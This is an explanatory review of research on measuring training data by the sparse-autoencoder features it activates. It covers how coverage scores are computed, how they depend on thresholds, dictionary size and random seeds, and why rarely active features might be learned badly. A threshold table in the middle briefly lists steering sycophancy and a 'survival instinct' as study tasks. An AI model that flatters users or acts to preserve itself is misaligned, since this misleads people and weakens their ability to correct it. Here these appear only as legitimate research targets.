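# Whether internal-feature coverage of training data predicts how models generalise and fail

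## Internal features and the claims made for coverage

Feature coverage describes a dataset by what it activates inside a language model. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As the model processes text, it builds internal representations that researchers can partly break down into separate patterns called features. A dataset's coverage is the share of a chosen set of features that at least one example in the dataset activates.

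The measure attracts interest because developers want to know where a model will fail before they deploy it. If the training examples never or rarely activate a feature, the model may do badly on inputs that depend on it, and developers would also know which examples to add. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Less is Enough* that coverage can be used both to predict how well a trained model performs and to identify the data it still needs.

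### Activations and features

Most current language models are transformers. For every token, a transformer carries a list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds its results to those numbers. This list is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes it as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations there. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that appears in several coverage studies, the list has 4,096 entries.

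A single unit, or neuron, in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so a high value does not show which of them is in the text. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a fixed mixture of all the entries in an activation, and the activation's strength along it is a single number. A feature is a direction that an analysis of the model treats as one unit, and it often matches a pattern that a person can recognise. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. A concept is the pattern as a person would describe it. A feature may match no concept, and a concept may spread over several features or match none.

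A model may hold more features than it has neurons, an arrangement researchers call superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that only n directions can be at exact right angles to one another in a space of n dimensions, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Features packed in this way interfere with one another, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. This interference stays low while few features are active at once, and most features are absent from most texts; a passage on tax law, for example, rarely mentions coral reefs. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models, partly because neurons with several unrelated meanings can also arise in networks that have room for one neuron per feature. They also list representations that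 no single direction describes well.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers have to extract a model's features, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activations using only a few features at a time from a large set.

The researchers begin by running the language model over a large body of text and recording the activations at one layer. Call one such record x. The encoder turns x into a much longer list f, with one number for each feature:

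f = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here W is a matrix and b a list of offsets, and the SAE learns both. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either inactive or active with some positive strength. The decoder then adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, to give a rebuilt activation x̂:

x̂ = Df + c

Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, and c is another learned list of offsets. The full set of features is the dictionary, and its size is the number of features, m. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make this loss small on average over all the recorded activations:

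loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The sparsity penalty is λ times the sum of the strengths, and a larger λ gives fewer active features but a poorer reconstruction. Researchers usually fix the length of every column of D at one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the columns to match, without reducing the number of active features.

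For example, suppose that activations have only two entries and that the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The dictionary can reconstruct the activation (3, 4) exactly with strengths of 3 along (1, 0) and 4 along (0, 1), or with a strength of 5 along (0.6, 0.8) alone. The penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature.

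Some SAEs impose sparsity directly instead of using the penalty. The *Qwen-Scope* SAEs (Qwen Team, 2026), released for the Qwen language models, keep only the 50 or 100 strongest features for each token and set the rest to zero.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Coverage cannot measure anything in the remaining variance, because no feature represents it.

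### Feature labels

The loss does not refer to meaning, so training yields only a numbered set of directions, and somebody still has to work out what feature 2039, for example, responds to. A feature label is a short description, in ordinary language, of what a feature responds to. People cannot write millions of labels, so another language model usually writes them.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) label features by first recording where each one is active in a sample of 10 million tokens. They then show a large model 40 short excerpts that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked, and ask it to describe the common pattern. To check this label, they measure how accurately a scoring model can use it to sort other excerpts into those that activate the feature and those that do not. Labels based only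 on the strongest activations tend to be too narrow, while labels based on the whole range of strengths can be too broad to mean much. Scoring labels can also cost more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports costs for 540 features of about $5 for the labels and $45 for the scoring.

A label fits best when the feature's values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) call this an interpretable feature in *Position*. A fluent label does not prove that a feature meets this standard. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists the relation between features and human concepts among the field's open questions.

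Labels can affect the coverage figure itself, because Li and colleagues count only features that are relevant to a given task. They use a language model, GPT-4o mini, to judge relevance from the ten text spans that activate a feature most strongly. For detecting toxic requests, feature 2039 counts because its spans contain questions about robbery and burglary, while feature 46477 is excluded because its spans consist of the word "According". A mistaken label would therefore change which gaps the method finds and which examples it generates to fill them.

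### Pre-training and post-training data

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then fine-tunes the model to shape how it responds. It uses far smaller datasets, such as instructions paired with good answers, or problems with a reward for solving them.

Most coverage studies measure only post-training data. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie et al., 2025) and *Follow the Features* (2026) use SAEs to choose examples for instruction tuning, post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. *H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui et al., 2026) does the same with a pool of 939,000 conversations, but its features come from a separate model that encodes the conversations, not from the model being trained. *Teach the Way It Thinks*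 (Jing, Dai et al., 2026) organises problems for reinforcement learning. Pre-training corpora are much harder to study this way because they are vast and companies seldom publish them.

This restriction changes the meaning of a missing feature, which is one that is active in a reference dataset but never in the training data under study. If that training data is a post-training set, the pattern may have appeared thousands of times in pre-training. When the SAE comes from the model before fine-tuning, the feature is in the dictionary because the model already represents something along that direction, even though the fine-tuning data never activates it.

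A feature's rarity also depends on the text in which it is measured. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) measures how often each feature is active in the text that trained the SAE. For one small model, this text is also the model's entire training data, because the researchers trained it from scratch on the same 650 million tokens of simple stories. For Llama 3.1 8B, they use an existing SAE trained on chat conversations, so a feature that is rare in those chats could be common in the model's pre-training corpus.

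### Three claims

Arguments for coverage often conflate three claims. One, the failure claim, is that within a single trained model, behaviours that rely on rare features (those active on few training examples) fail more often than behaviours that rely on common ones. Suresh and colleagues argue a version of this, reasoning that an input unlike the training text will activate more features, often rarely active ones. They propose flagging such inputs before the model answers.

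The dataset claim is that training sets with higher coverage produce better models. Li and colleagues support it by showing mathematically that a post-trained model's error cannot exceed the sum of two quantities, one of which grows with the distance between the task's data and the training data. They use coverage as a practical way to reduce that distance. Lowering this upper bound does not necessarily lower the error, so the argument gives a reason to expect the claim to hold but does not guarantee it.

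The repair claim is that if developers add examples that activate missing features, the model becomes more robust, meaning that it copes better with inputs unlike those in its training data. Li and colleagues built their method to generate such examples, although they aim to improve performance on a chosen task, which is somewhat different from robustness.

An active feature indicates only that a pattern is present, and the model may still handle that pattern badly. The Qwen Team describe each feature as a "micro-capability", which makes the three claims easy to treat as one. If that description were literally true, a feature that the training data never activated would be a skill the model had never practised, and all three claims would more or less follow.

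An invented example shows how one claim about coverage can be true while another is false. A library fine-tunes a model on 100 questions with answers. Its staff choose five features that should matter, and for simplicity each question activates exactly one of them.

| Feature | Training examples that activate it |
|---|---|
| Opening hours | 50 |
| Overdue fines | 30 |
| Renewals | 19 |
| Loans from other libraries | 1 |
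| Braille books | 0 |

Coverage is four features out of five, or 80 per cent. The loans feature is rare and the braille feature is missing.

If the model gets half of all loan questions wrong and nearly everything about hours, fines and renewals right, the failure claim holds. Now suppose a neighbouring library has 20 examples for each feature, and so full coverage, but its staff copied the answers from an outdated leaflet and its model does worse on every subject. Higher coverage then goes with a worse model, which counts against the dataset claim. Cui and colleagues similarly warn that rare or noisy examples can score highly on coverage without being useful to learn from. Ten new braille answers might not help the first library either, if braille questions depend on a catalogue that the model cannot consult.

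Suppose the model answers loan questions well, because the right reply is always to send the same form, but answers questions about fines badly, because they need arithmetic. The failures now involve a common feature, so the failure claim is false of this model. The dataset claim could still hold across a dozen libraries if those that took the trouble to cover braille also wrote clearer answers throughout. Coverage would then predict quality without causing it, and adding braille examples to a carelessly written dataset might change nothing.

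Repair can also succeed on its own. The library adds ten correct braille answers, and the model begins to handle braille questions it used to get wrong, even oddly worded ones. The model could still answer the rare loan questions perfectly, and coverage could still be unrelated to quality across the dozen libraries if their answers differ enough in accuracy to hide any effect of coverage.

The failure claim would be wrong if inputs that activate rare features failed no more often than other inputs. If they did fail more often, difficulty could be a confounder, since harder inputs may be more likely both to activate rare features and to go wrong. If the association disappeared among inputs of equal difficulty, rare features could still serve as a warning sign, but their rarity would not be the cause of the failures.

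The dataset claim would lose its support if training sets of equal size and quality but different coverage produced equally good models, or if randomly chosen examples worked as well as examples chosen for coverage. Comparisons between models need particular care because, as the Qwen Team note, longer training tends to improve results on all standard tests at once, which can make unrelated abilities look connected.

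A test of the repair claim needs a control set with the same number of new examples, of the same quality, that activate none of the missing features. If the control set helped just as much, the improvement would be due to the extra data and not to the features. The claim would also fail if the model improved only on questions that closely resemble the added examples.

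## How coverage is measured and what the number depends on

Testing any of these claims requires a coverage score. To compute one, researchers choose a layer of the model, a dictionary, an activation threshold, a rule for which features matter and a reference dataset. The same training data can score very differently under different choices.

### From text to a score

Li and colleagues call their score Feature Activation Coverage (FAC). For Llama 3.1 8B, they record the activations at layer 16, halfway through the model, and pass them through an SAE with 65,536 features that keeps only the 20 strongest on each token. This gives each text a grid of numbers, with one row per feature and one column per token.

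Texts differ in length, so Li and colleagues reduce each row to its largest value. If Zᵢ(x, t) is the strength of feature i on token t of text x, this value is

gᵢ(x) = max over t of Zᵢ(x, t)

They leave out the tokens of the chat template, the fixed wording that precedes every user's message. Feature i counts as active on the text if gᵢ(x) is greater than the activation threshold, δ. For example, an invented request of four tokens might give these strengths:

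| Feature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Maximum | Active at δ = 0 | Active at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 0 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Banks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Cookery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |

Taking the maximum counts a feature that is strong on one word as much as one that is strong throughout the text. It also gives a long text more chances than a short one to activate any given feature. The queries that Li and colleagues used to train their SAE average 178 tokens. With 20 features active on each token, a query of that length could activate up to 3,560 features at a threshold of zero.

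The next step is the relevance filter, in which GPT-4o mini rates each feature "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No", and Li and colleagues drop those rated "No". Among the features that remain, let F_anchor be those that at least one example in the anchor set activates. The anchor set is the reference dataset that stands for the target task. Let F_data be those that at least one example in the dataset under study activates. The score is

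FAC = |F_data| / |F_anchor|

where the bars stand for the number of features in a set. The missing features are those in F_anchor but not in F_data. Taken literally, the formula can exceed 100 per cent, because a dataset may activate relevant features that the anchor set does not. To obtain a true share, the numerator should include only features that belong to both sets.

For toxicity detection, Li and colleagues use an anchor set of 8,637 examples from a public collection of conversations and find 214 features missing from their initial data. They then generate synthetic examples to activate these features. Every score they report for the toxicity examples is a whole number divided by 214, and every score for another task, with only five missing features, is a multiple of 20 per cent. The denominator therefore seems to be the number of missing features, not the number of features in the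 anchor set. If so, a score of 81.78 per cent means that the synthetic examples activate 175 of the 214 missing features. The combined training data would then cover at least that share of all relevant features, and probably more.

The score also depends on how well the relevance filter works. Two human annotators confirmed 84 to 86 per cent of a sample of features that GPT-4o mini had selected as relevant. The sample contained only selected features, so this check did not measure how many relevant ones the filter had wrongly dropped. In a separate test, Li and colleagues flipped 20 per cent of the relevance labels. The lists of missing features before and after the change shared 67 per cent of their combined entries, and FAC fell from 81.8 to 72.9 per cent. The score of a toxicity classifier trained on the resulting data fell from 62.60 to 59.69. This score is the area under the precision-recall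 curve, on a scale of 0 to 100, and is higher when a classifier catches more toxic requests with fewer false alarms.

Labels are especially hard to check for rare features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature active on about 0.01 per cent of tokens, some of them mentions of Socrates and the rest of Los Angeles. A random sample of text may well contain neither, in which case it can't be used to test the feature's label. If the label mentions only Socrates, the relevance filter will evaluate the feature on only one of the two subjects it responds to.

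### What a yes-or-no count leaves out

One example is enough to cover a feature, so a feature active on one of 10,000 examples counts as much as one active on 5,000. The score can therefore be used to identify missing features, but it does not distinguish rare features from common ones. The claim about failure concerns rare features, so testing it requires counting the examples that activate each feature.

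Coverage also tends to rise with the size of the dataset. If each example activates a feature with probability p, independently of the others, then n examples cover it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A feature with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being active in any one example has an 18 per cent chance of being active somewhere in 200 examples and an 86 per cent chance in 2,000. A fair comparison between two datasets therefore needs equal numbers of examples, preferably of similar length. A larger anchor set will also activate more rare features, which adds to the number of features the training data has to cover.

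Li and colleagues tried two variants that use more than a yes or a no. The frequency-weighted version weights each feature by the share of generated examples that activate it, and the magnitude-weighted version by its average strength across those examples. They describe both in words and do not give a formula. The simplest way to write them is

weighted FAC = (sum of wᵢ over all features i in F_anchor) / |F_anchor|

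where wᵢ is the share of examples or the average strength, perhaps after some rescaling. Ordinary FAC is the case in which wᵢ is 1 for a covered feature and 0 for a missing one.

| Version | Reported FAC (%) | Toxicity classifier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 81.78 | 62.60 |
| Frequency-weighted | 79.44 | 61.74 |
| Magnitude-weighted | 83.65 | 63.01 |

Li and colleagues infer that it matters more which features the data covers than how often or how strongly it activates them. The classifier scores fit that view, but they come from a single task and lie within 1.3 points of one another. In the FAC column, both weighted figures are again whole numbers divided by 214 (170/214 and 179/214), which would be unlikely if they were weighted averages. They are probably ordinary counts for data that the researchers generated with each version. If so, they don't measure how much weighting changes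 the score of a fixed dataset.

### The activation threshold

Raising the threshold lowers the score, often by a lot. Li and colleagues scored their synthetic examples for five tasks at three thresholds:

| Task | Missing features | δ = 0 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 214 | 81.8% | 45.8% | 40.7% |
| Judging helpful answers | 312 | 87.8% | 52.2% | 42.0% |
| Following instructions | 2,004 | 91.4% | 61.6% | 52.9% |
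| Steering sycophancy | 5 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| Steering survival instinct | 7 | 71.4% | 57.1% | 42.9% |

On the toxicity data, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the score by almost half, although the examples stay the same. More than a third of the 214 features are active at the lower threshold but too weak to pass the higher one. In the sycophancy task, each feature accounts for 20 percentage points of the score, so a slight change in the strength of one activation can move the score by that much.

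The ranking of methods depends less on the threshold than the scores do. Li and colleagues compared these toxicity examples with a second set from a simpler prompting method, which scored 69.6, 41.1 and 31.8 per cent at the three thresholds. The simpler method scored lower at every threshold, but its score at a threshold of 0 is well above the better method's score at a threshold of 1. Anyone comparing figures from two studies therefore has to check that both used the same threshold.

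The right threshold is not obvious. Weak activations may be noise, including the interference between features that superposition causes. A strict threshold removes that noise, but it also removes real patterns whose features rarely activate strongly. Li and colleagues tried six thresholds from 0 to 4 when generating training data. The toxicity classifier improved as the threshold rose from 1 to 2 and was worse at 4, where few features were left to target. Researchers can tune the threshold for a given task, but they have to train and test models to do it, whereas coverage was appealing because it might predict performance in advance.

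### Dictionary size and feature splitting

Li and colleagues also repeated the toxicity experiment with dictionaries of three sizes. The classifier scored 59.74 with 16,384 features, 62.60 with 65,536, and 62.67 with 131,072. They conclude that their method is not very sensitive to dictionary size.

The result shows that performance on the task is fairly stable across the three dictionaries. Li and colleagues compared the classifiers but not the lists of missing features, so the lists may differ. Different lists could lead to similar training data. For example, one list might contain a single feature for theft and another separate features for shoplifting and burglary, but a language model could write much the same requests from either.

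The lists are likely to differ because, as a dictionary grows, several narrower features often replace a broad one, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, which respond to letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters respectively.

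Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for dogs, and a training set mentions Labradors and poodles. The set covers the dog feature, so coverage of dogs is 100 per cent. In a larger dictionary, that feature has split into ten breed features, and the same data activates two of them. Coverage of dogs is now 20 per cent, and eight breeds are listed as missing. Whether the missing breeds matter depends on the task. A model that gives general advice on feeding dogs may not need examples about whippets, but a model that identifies breeds probably does.

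Splitting can also raise the score. If the small dictionary has only two features, dog and parrot, and the data covers only dog, coverage is 50 per cent. If a larger dictionary splits the dog feature into ten breeds, all of which appear in the data, coverage rises to 10 features out of 11, or 91 per cent, even though the data still contains no parrots.

Larger dictionaries divide old features and also add new ones. Leask and colleagues inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model. Some insertions reduced the reconstruction error, which means the feature carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others increased the error because the smaller dictionary already represented the same information, which was then added twice. The features that reduced the error mostly had directions unlike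 any in the smaller dictionary. If a feature is missing from the data only when coverage is measured with a large dictionary, the data may therefore lack something the smaller dictionary could not represent, or it may lack only a narrower version of something it already covers.

Larger dictionaries can also combine features that smaller ones keep separate. Leask and colleagues describe a small dictionary with three features for colours (red, green and blue) and three for shapes (circle, square and triangle). A larger dictionary might instead have nine features, one for each coloured shape, because it can then represent a blue square with one active feature instead of two. Suppose the training data contains only blue squares, red circles and green triangles. It activates all six features of the small dictionary, for 100 per cent coverage, but only three of the nine in the larger one, for 33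 per cent. The lower score may be more useful here, because the data lacks red squares, though a model that has learned colours and shapes separately might still handle them. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits their task.

For some concepts, splitting is hard to avoid at any size. Language models can represent the months of the year as a ring, and a ring lies in a plane, which has two dimensions, whereas a feature has only one direction. If an SAE may use only one feature for each month, it has to approximate every point on the ring with the nearest direction available, and a closer approximation takes more directions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this. When a concept fills d dimensions and the SAE may use only k features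 at once, with k smaller than d, the number of features it needs is at least proportional to

(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where t is the length of the activation and ε is the largest error allowed. For the ring, d is 2 and k is 1, so halving the error doubles this minimum. They also prove that the sparsity penalty can favour extra directions even when the existing ones suffice, as in the earlier example with the direction (0.6, 0.8).

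Dalili and Mahdavi select 77 features in Mistral 7B that respond to the names of months. A training set that mentions only January and July could leave dozens of these features uncovered, although a person would count ten missing months.

### Features that stay silent when they should be active

When a feature doesn't activate on a dataset, this normally suggests that the data lacks the corresponding pattern, but sometimes the pattern is present and the feature fails to respond to it.

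One cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some of its cases because a more specific feature already covers them. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a feature for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". If the lion feature's direction already includes the part of the activation that represents an initial L, the SAE doesn't need the general feature for that word. Training for sparsity favours leaving it inactive. The general feature then activates on "lamp" and "letter" but not on "lion".

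Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) describe the same relation between mathematics and algebra in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. A training set of 1,000 algebra problems might activate the algebra feature but never the mathematics feature. Mathematics would then count as a missing feature, even though every problem in the set is a mathematics problem.

Features can also fail to activate on paraphrases without such a clear reason. Tian and colleagues define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to those that normally activate it. To measure this, they show a language model 15 examples that activate a feature, ask it to write 10 similar texts, and count how many of these activate the feature. They applied the method to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using a dictionary of about a million features. Of 1,347 features that scored highly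 for interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

Tian and colleagues checked whether the new texts were bad imitations by asking people to compare them with the originals without knowing which were which. The annotators rated 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83 per cent of the texts that had activated it. The failures therefore seem to be caused mostly by the features rather than by poor imitation.

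Low sensitivity matters most when the data contains few relevant examples. If a feature has a sensitivity of 0.2 and the data contains three independent examples of its concept, the chance that none of them activates it is 0.8³, or 51 per cent. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the chance is 0.1 per cent. Average sensitivity also falls as dictionaries grow, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. A larger dictionary may therefore reveal finer gaps in coverage but also produce more false ones. These averages come from relatively common features, because Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens. The sensitivity of rarer features, which matter more for coverage, could be higher or lower.

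Dead features are never active on any input. They can form when no activation gives a positive value along a feature's starting direction. The feature then contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training does not adjust it. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with identical settings on different models and found almost no dead features for GPT-2, but 72 per cent for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The difference comes mainly from activations in which a large constant part, the same for every input, outweighs the part that varies. Subtracting the average activation before training removes most of the problem. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead features for every language model they tested.

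Dead features have little direct effect on FAC because they are also inactive in the anchor set, so they never enter the denominator. They matter if researchers measure coverage over a whole dictionary, because if 10 per cent of features are dead, no dataset can score above 90 per cent. Dead features can also be hard to distinguish from very rare ones. A feature that is inactive over a million tokens may be dead, or it may respond to something that occurs once in ten million.

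### Agreement between dictionaries

All these problems can arise within a single dictionary. Another problem is that a second SAE trained on the same activations may learn different features, because SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and different seeds can lead to different dictionaries.

To measure the difference, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs of about 32,000 features on Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each feature has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder, so they did the pairing once for each. They counted a feature as shared if it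 had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

The two dictionaries shared only 42 per cent of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30 per cent. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unshared features have clear meanings. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A developer who used a different seed might never learn whether the training data covered that pattern.

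The proportion of features shared between seeds varies with the type and size of the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose note that Leask and colleagues, among others, had found more than 90 per cent of features shared between seeds on GPT-2. Those dictionaries were smaller and used a sparsity penalty instead of keeping a fixed number of features per token. In Paulo and Belrose's own tests, the proportion was also higher for SAEs that used a penalty than for those that kept a fixed number of features, and lower for larger dictionaries than for smaller ones.

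Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. Using SAEs of 16,384 features on Pythia 160M, they found an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features from different seeds. Their best results came from SAEs that keep a fixed number of features, the type that Paulo and Belrose found less consistent. Tuning may explain part of the disagreement, since Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the most consistent features for each type of SAE. The headline figures also measure different things, since Song and colleagues report an average similarity, while Paulo and Belrose report the share of features that pass a similarity test. If 70 per cent of pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest 0.38, the average would be 0.80, but 30 per cent of features would fail that test.

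Song and colleagues also break their results down by how often a feature is active:

| Activations per million tokens | Number of features | Average similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4 to 54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

The rarest features are by far the least reproducible. In simulations where they knew the true features, Song and colleagues traced this to the limited size of the dictionary. When there are more true features than dictionary entries, common groups of features get a disproportionate share of the entries. In one simulation, a group's share grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group ten times rarer than another received about 1/25 as many entries. The rare groups then have too few entries to represent all their features, and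 different training seeds fill those entries differently.

Paulo and Belrose also found that the least active features were the ones no other dictionary shared, although many other unshared features were active quite often. This is a problem for measuring coverage because the features that a dataset fails to activate are likely to be rare, as the formula for dataset size implies. A list of missing features therefore comes largely from the least reproducible part of the dictionary.

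The amount of data used to train the SAE also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The results below are for Gemma 2 2B. In them, a feature has a counterpart if the encoder and decoder comparisons match it to the same feature in the reference SAE. A strict match also requires a similarity above 0.7 in both comparisons.

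| Type of SAE | Training tokens | Counterpart | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of features (on average) | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| Fixed number of features (on average) | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| Fixed number of features (on average) | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| Sparsity penalty | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| Sparsity penalty | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| Sparsity penalty | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

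A match between features from two runs is, on its own, weak evidence that they mean the same thing. In one pair with moderate similarity, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical terms, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. Yet the SAEs trained on 25 and 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a dictionary's features, or the gaps researchers find with them, would reappear in another run. More training data also did not consistently reduce absorption.

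Li and colleagues trained their SAE, which keeps a fixed number of features, on three passes over about 113 million tokens. The Gemma and Pythia results don't show how reproducible this dictionary is, but they are a reason to check that before treating its 214 missing features as facts about the data.

### Stable spaces and unstable directions

One reply is that two SAEs may learn different individual features that span much the same space, and so describe the same information with different sets of axes. Ghosh and colleagues cite two studies that support this. Lan and others found that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar even across different language models. Gerasimov and others found that features which change with the seed tend to lie in small groups of dimensions that reappear from run to run, and that these features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction.

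A dataset's coverage score can change with the SAE dictionary used to measure it. Suppose one dictionary has features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has features along (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). A dataset whose only activation is (4, 3) activates both features of the first dictionary, with strengths of 4 and 3, but only the first feature of the second, with a strength of 5. Coverage is therefore 100 per cent with the first dictionary and 50 per cent with the second, even though both reconstruct the activation perfectly.

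The finding that unstable features contribute little may also be misleading for rare features, because a feature active on only a handful of tokens barely affects an average over millions, however important it is on those tokens.

Researchers could instead measure coverage over groups of related features. Dalili and Mahdavi propose an SAE that learns subspaces rather than single directions, and in Mistral 7B one of its groups contains the complete ring of months. Such a group would be less prone to splitting, but a single mention of January would count as covering the whole calendar. Researchers would therefore also have to measure how much of each subspace the data fills. A simpler precaution is to train several SAEs with different seeds and sizes and check which gaps recur. A pattern missing in most of them is more likely to be missing from the data, unless none of the SAEs represents it.

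## Why rarely activated features might be learned badly

Even an accurate list of rare and missing features would be of little use unless models handled those features worse than common ones. The theoretical reasons to expect this concern a model's limited capacity, the order in which it learns skills, and the difference between its training data and the inputs it later receives. All of these reasons rest on assumptions that may not hold for large language models.

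### Competition for space

Elhage and colleagues study superposition in a very small network that compresses the strengths of n features into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to recover them. If x is the list of strengths, the network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Its length is about 1 if the network represents the feature fully and 0 if it ignores it. The researchers decide how often each feature is active and how heavily an error on it counts, which they call its importance, Iᵢ. In a simpler version without the ReLU, training minimises roughly

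Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. This simpler network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. The ReLU filters out small amounts of interference, so the full network can represent more, provided that few are active at once.

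In one experiment, five equally important features share two dimensions, and each is active 5 per cent of the time. Their directions form a regular pentagon. As the researchers make one feature rarer, the other directions move towards it and leave it less space. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution no longer represents it, even though an error on it still counts as much as before.

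Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, train the same kind of network on 10,000 features. When all features are equally important, the cost of ignoring one that is active with probability p is

(v² + σ²)p − v²p²

where v is its average strength when active and σ² is the variance of that strength. For small p the cost is almost proportional to p, so ignoring a feature that is 100 times rarer costs about 100 times less. The cost of including a feature is the interference it brings, which falls as the network gets wider. A widening network therefore takes in the common features first and the rarest last. Above a critical width it represents all of them, but the common ones still occupy more of the space and suffer less interference.

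Rarity can also help a network represent features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes rare features as easier to pack into shared dimensions because they are seldom active together. If every feature becomes rarer, the network can represent more of them, but it leaves out a feature that is rare compared with the others.

Large language models may have enough room to avoid dropping features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, compare two cases. Under weak superposition, a network represents the most frequent features cleanly and ignores the rest, and its loss is close to

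L = 4/3 × (the sum of pᵢ over the ignored features)

where 4/3 is the average squared strength of an active feature in their data. Here the loss follows directly from how often the ignored features occur. Under strong superposition, the network represents every feature with some overlap, and the loss is inversely proportional to its width for a wide range of feature frequencies.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on width fell roughly as width to the power −0.91, close to the −1 expected under strong superposition. This counts against the idea that large models leave rare features out. But the researchers treated each token as one feature and measured overlap only in the final matrix, which turns activations into token predictions. The more abstract features that SAEs extract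 from middle layers could behave differently.

Rare features are still at a disadvantage in the strongly superposed toy networks, where their directions are shorter and overlap more. How much this harms them depends on how later layers read them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features stored along a single dimension. When the features are very rare, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear readout leaves half the variance of each unexplained.

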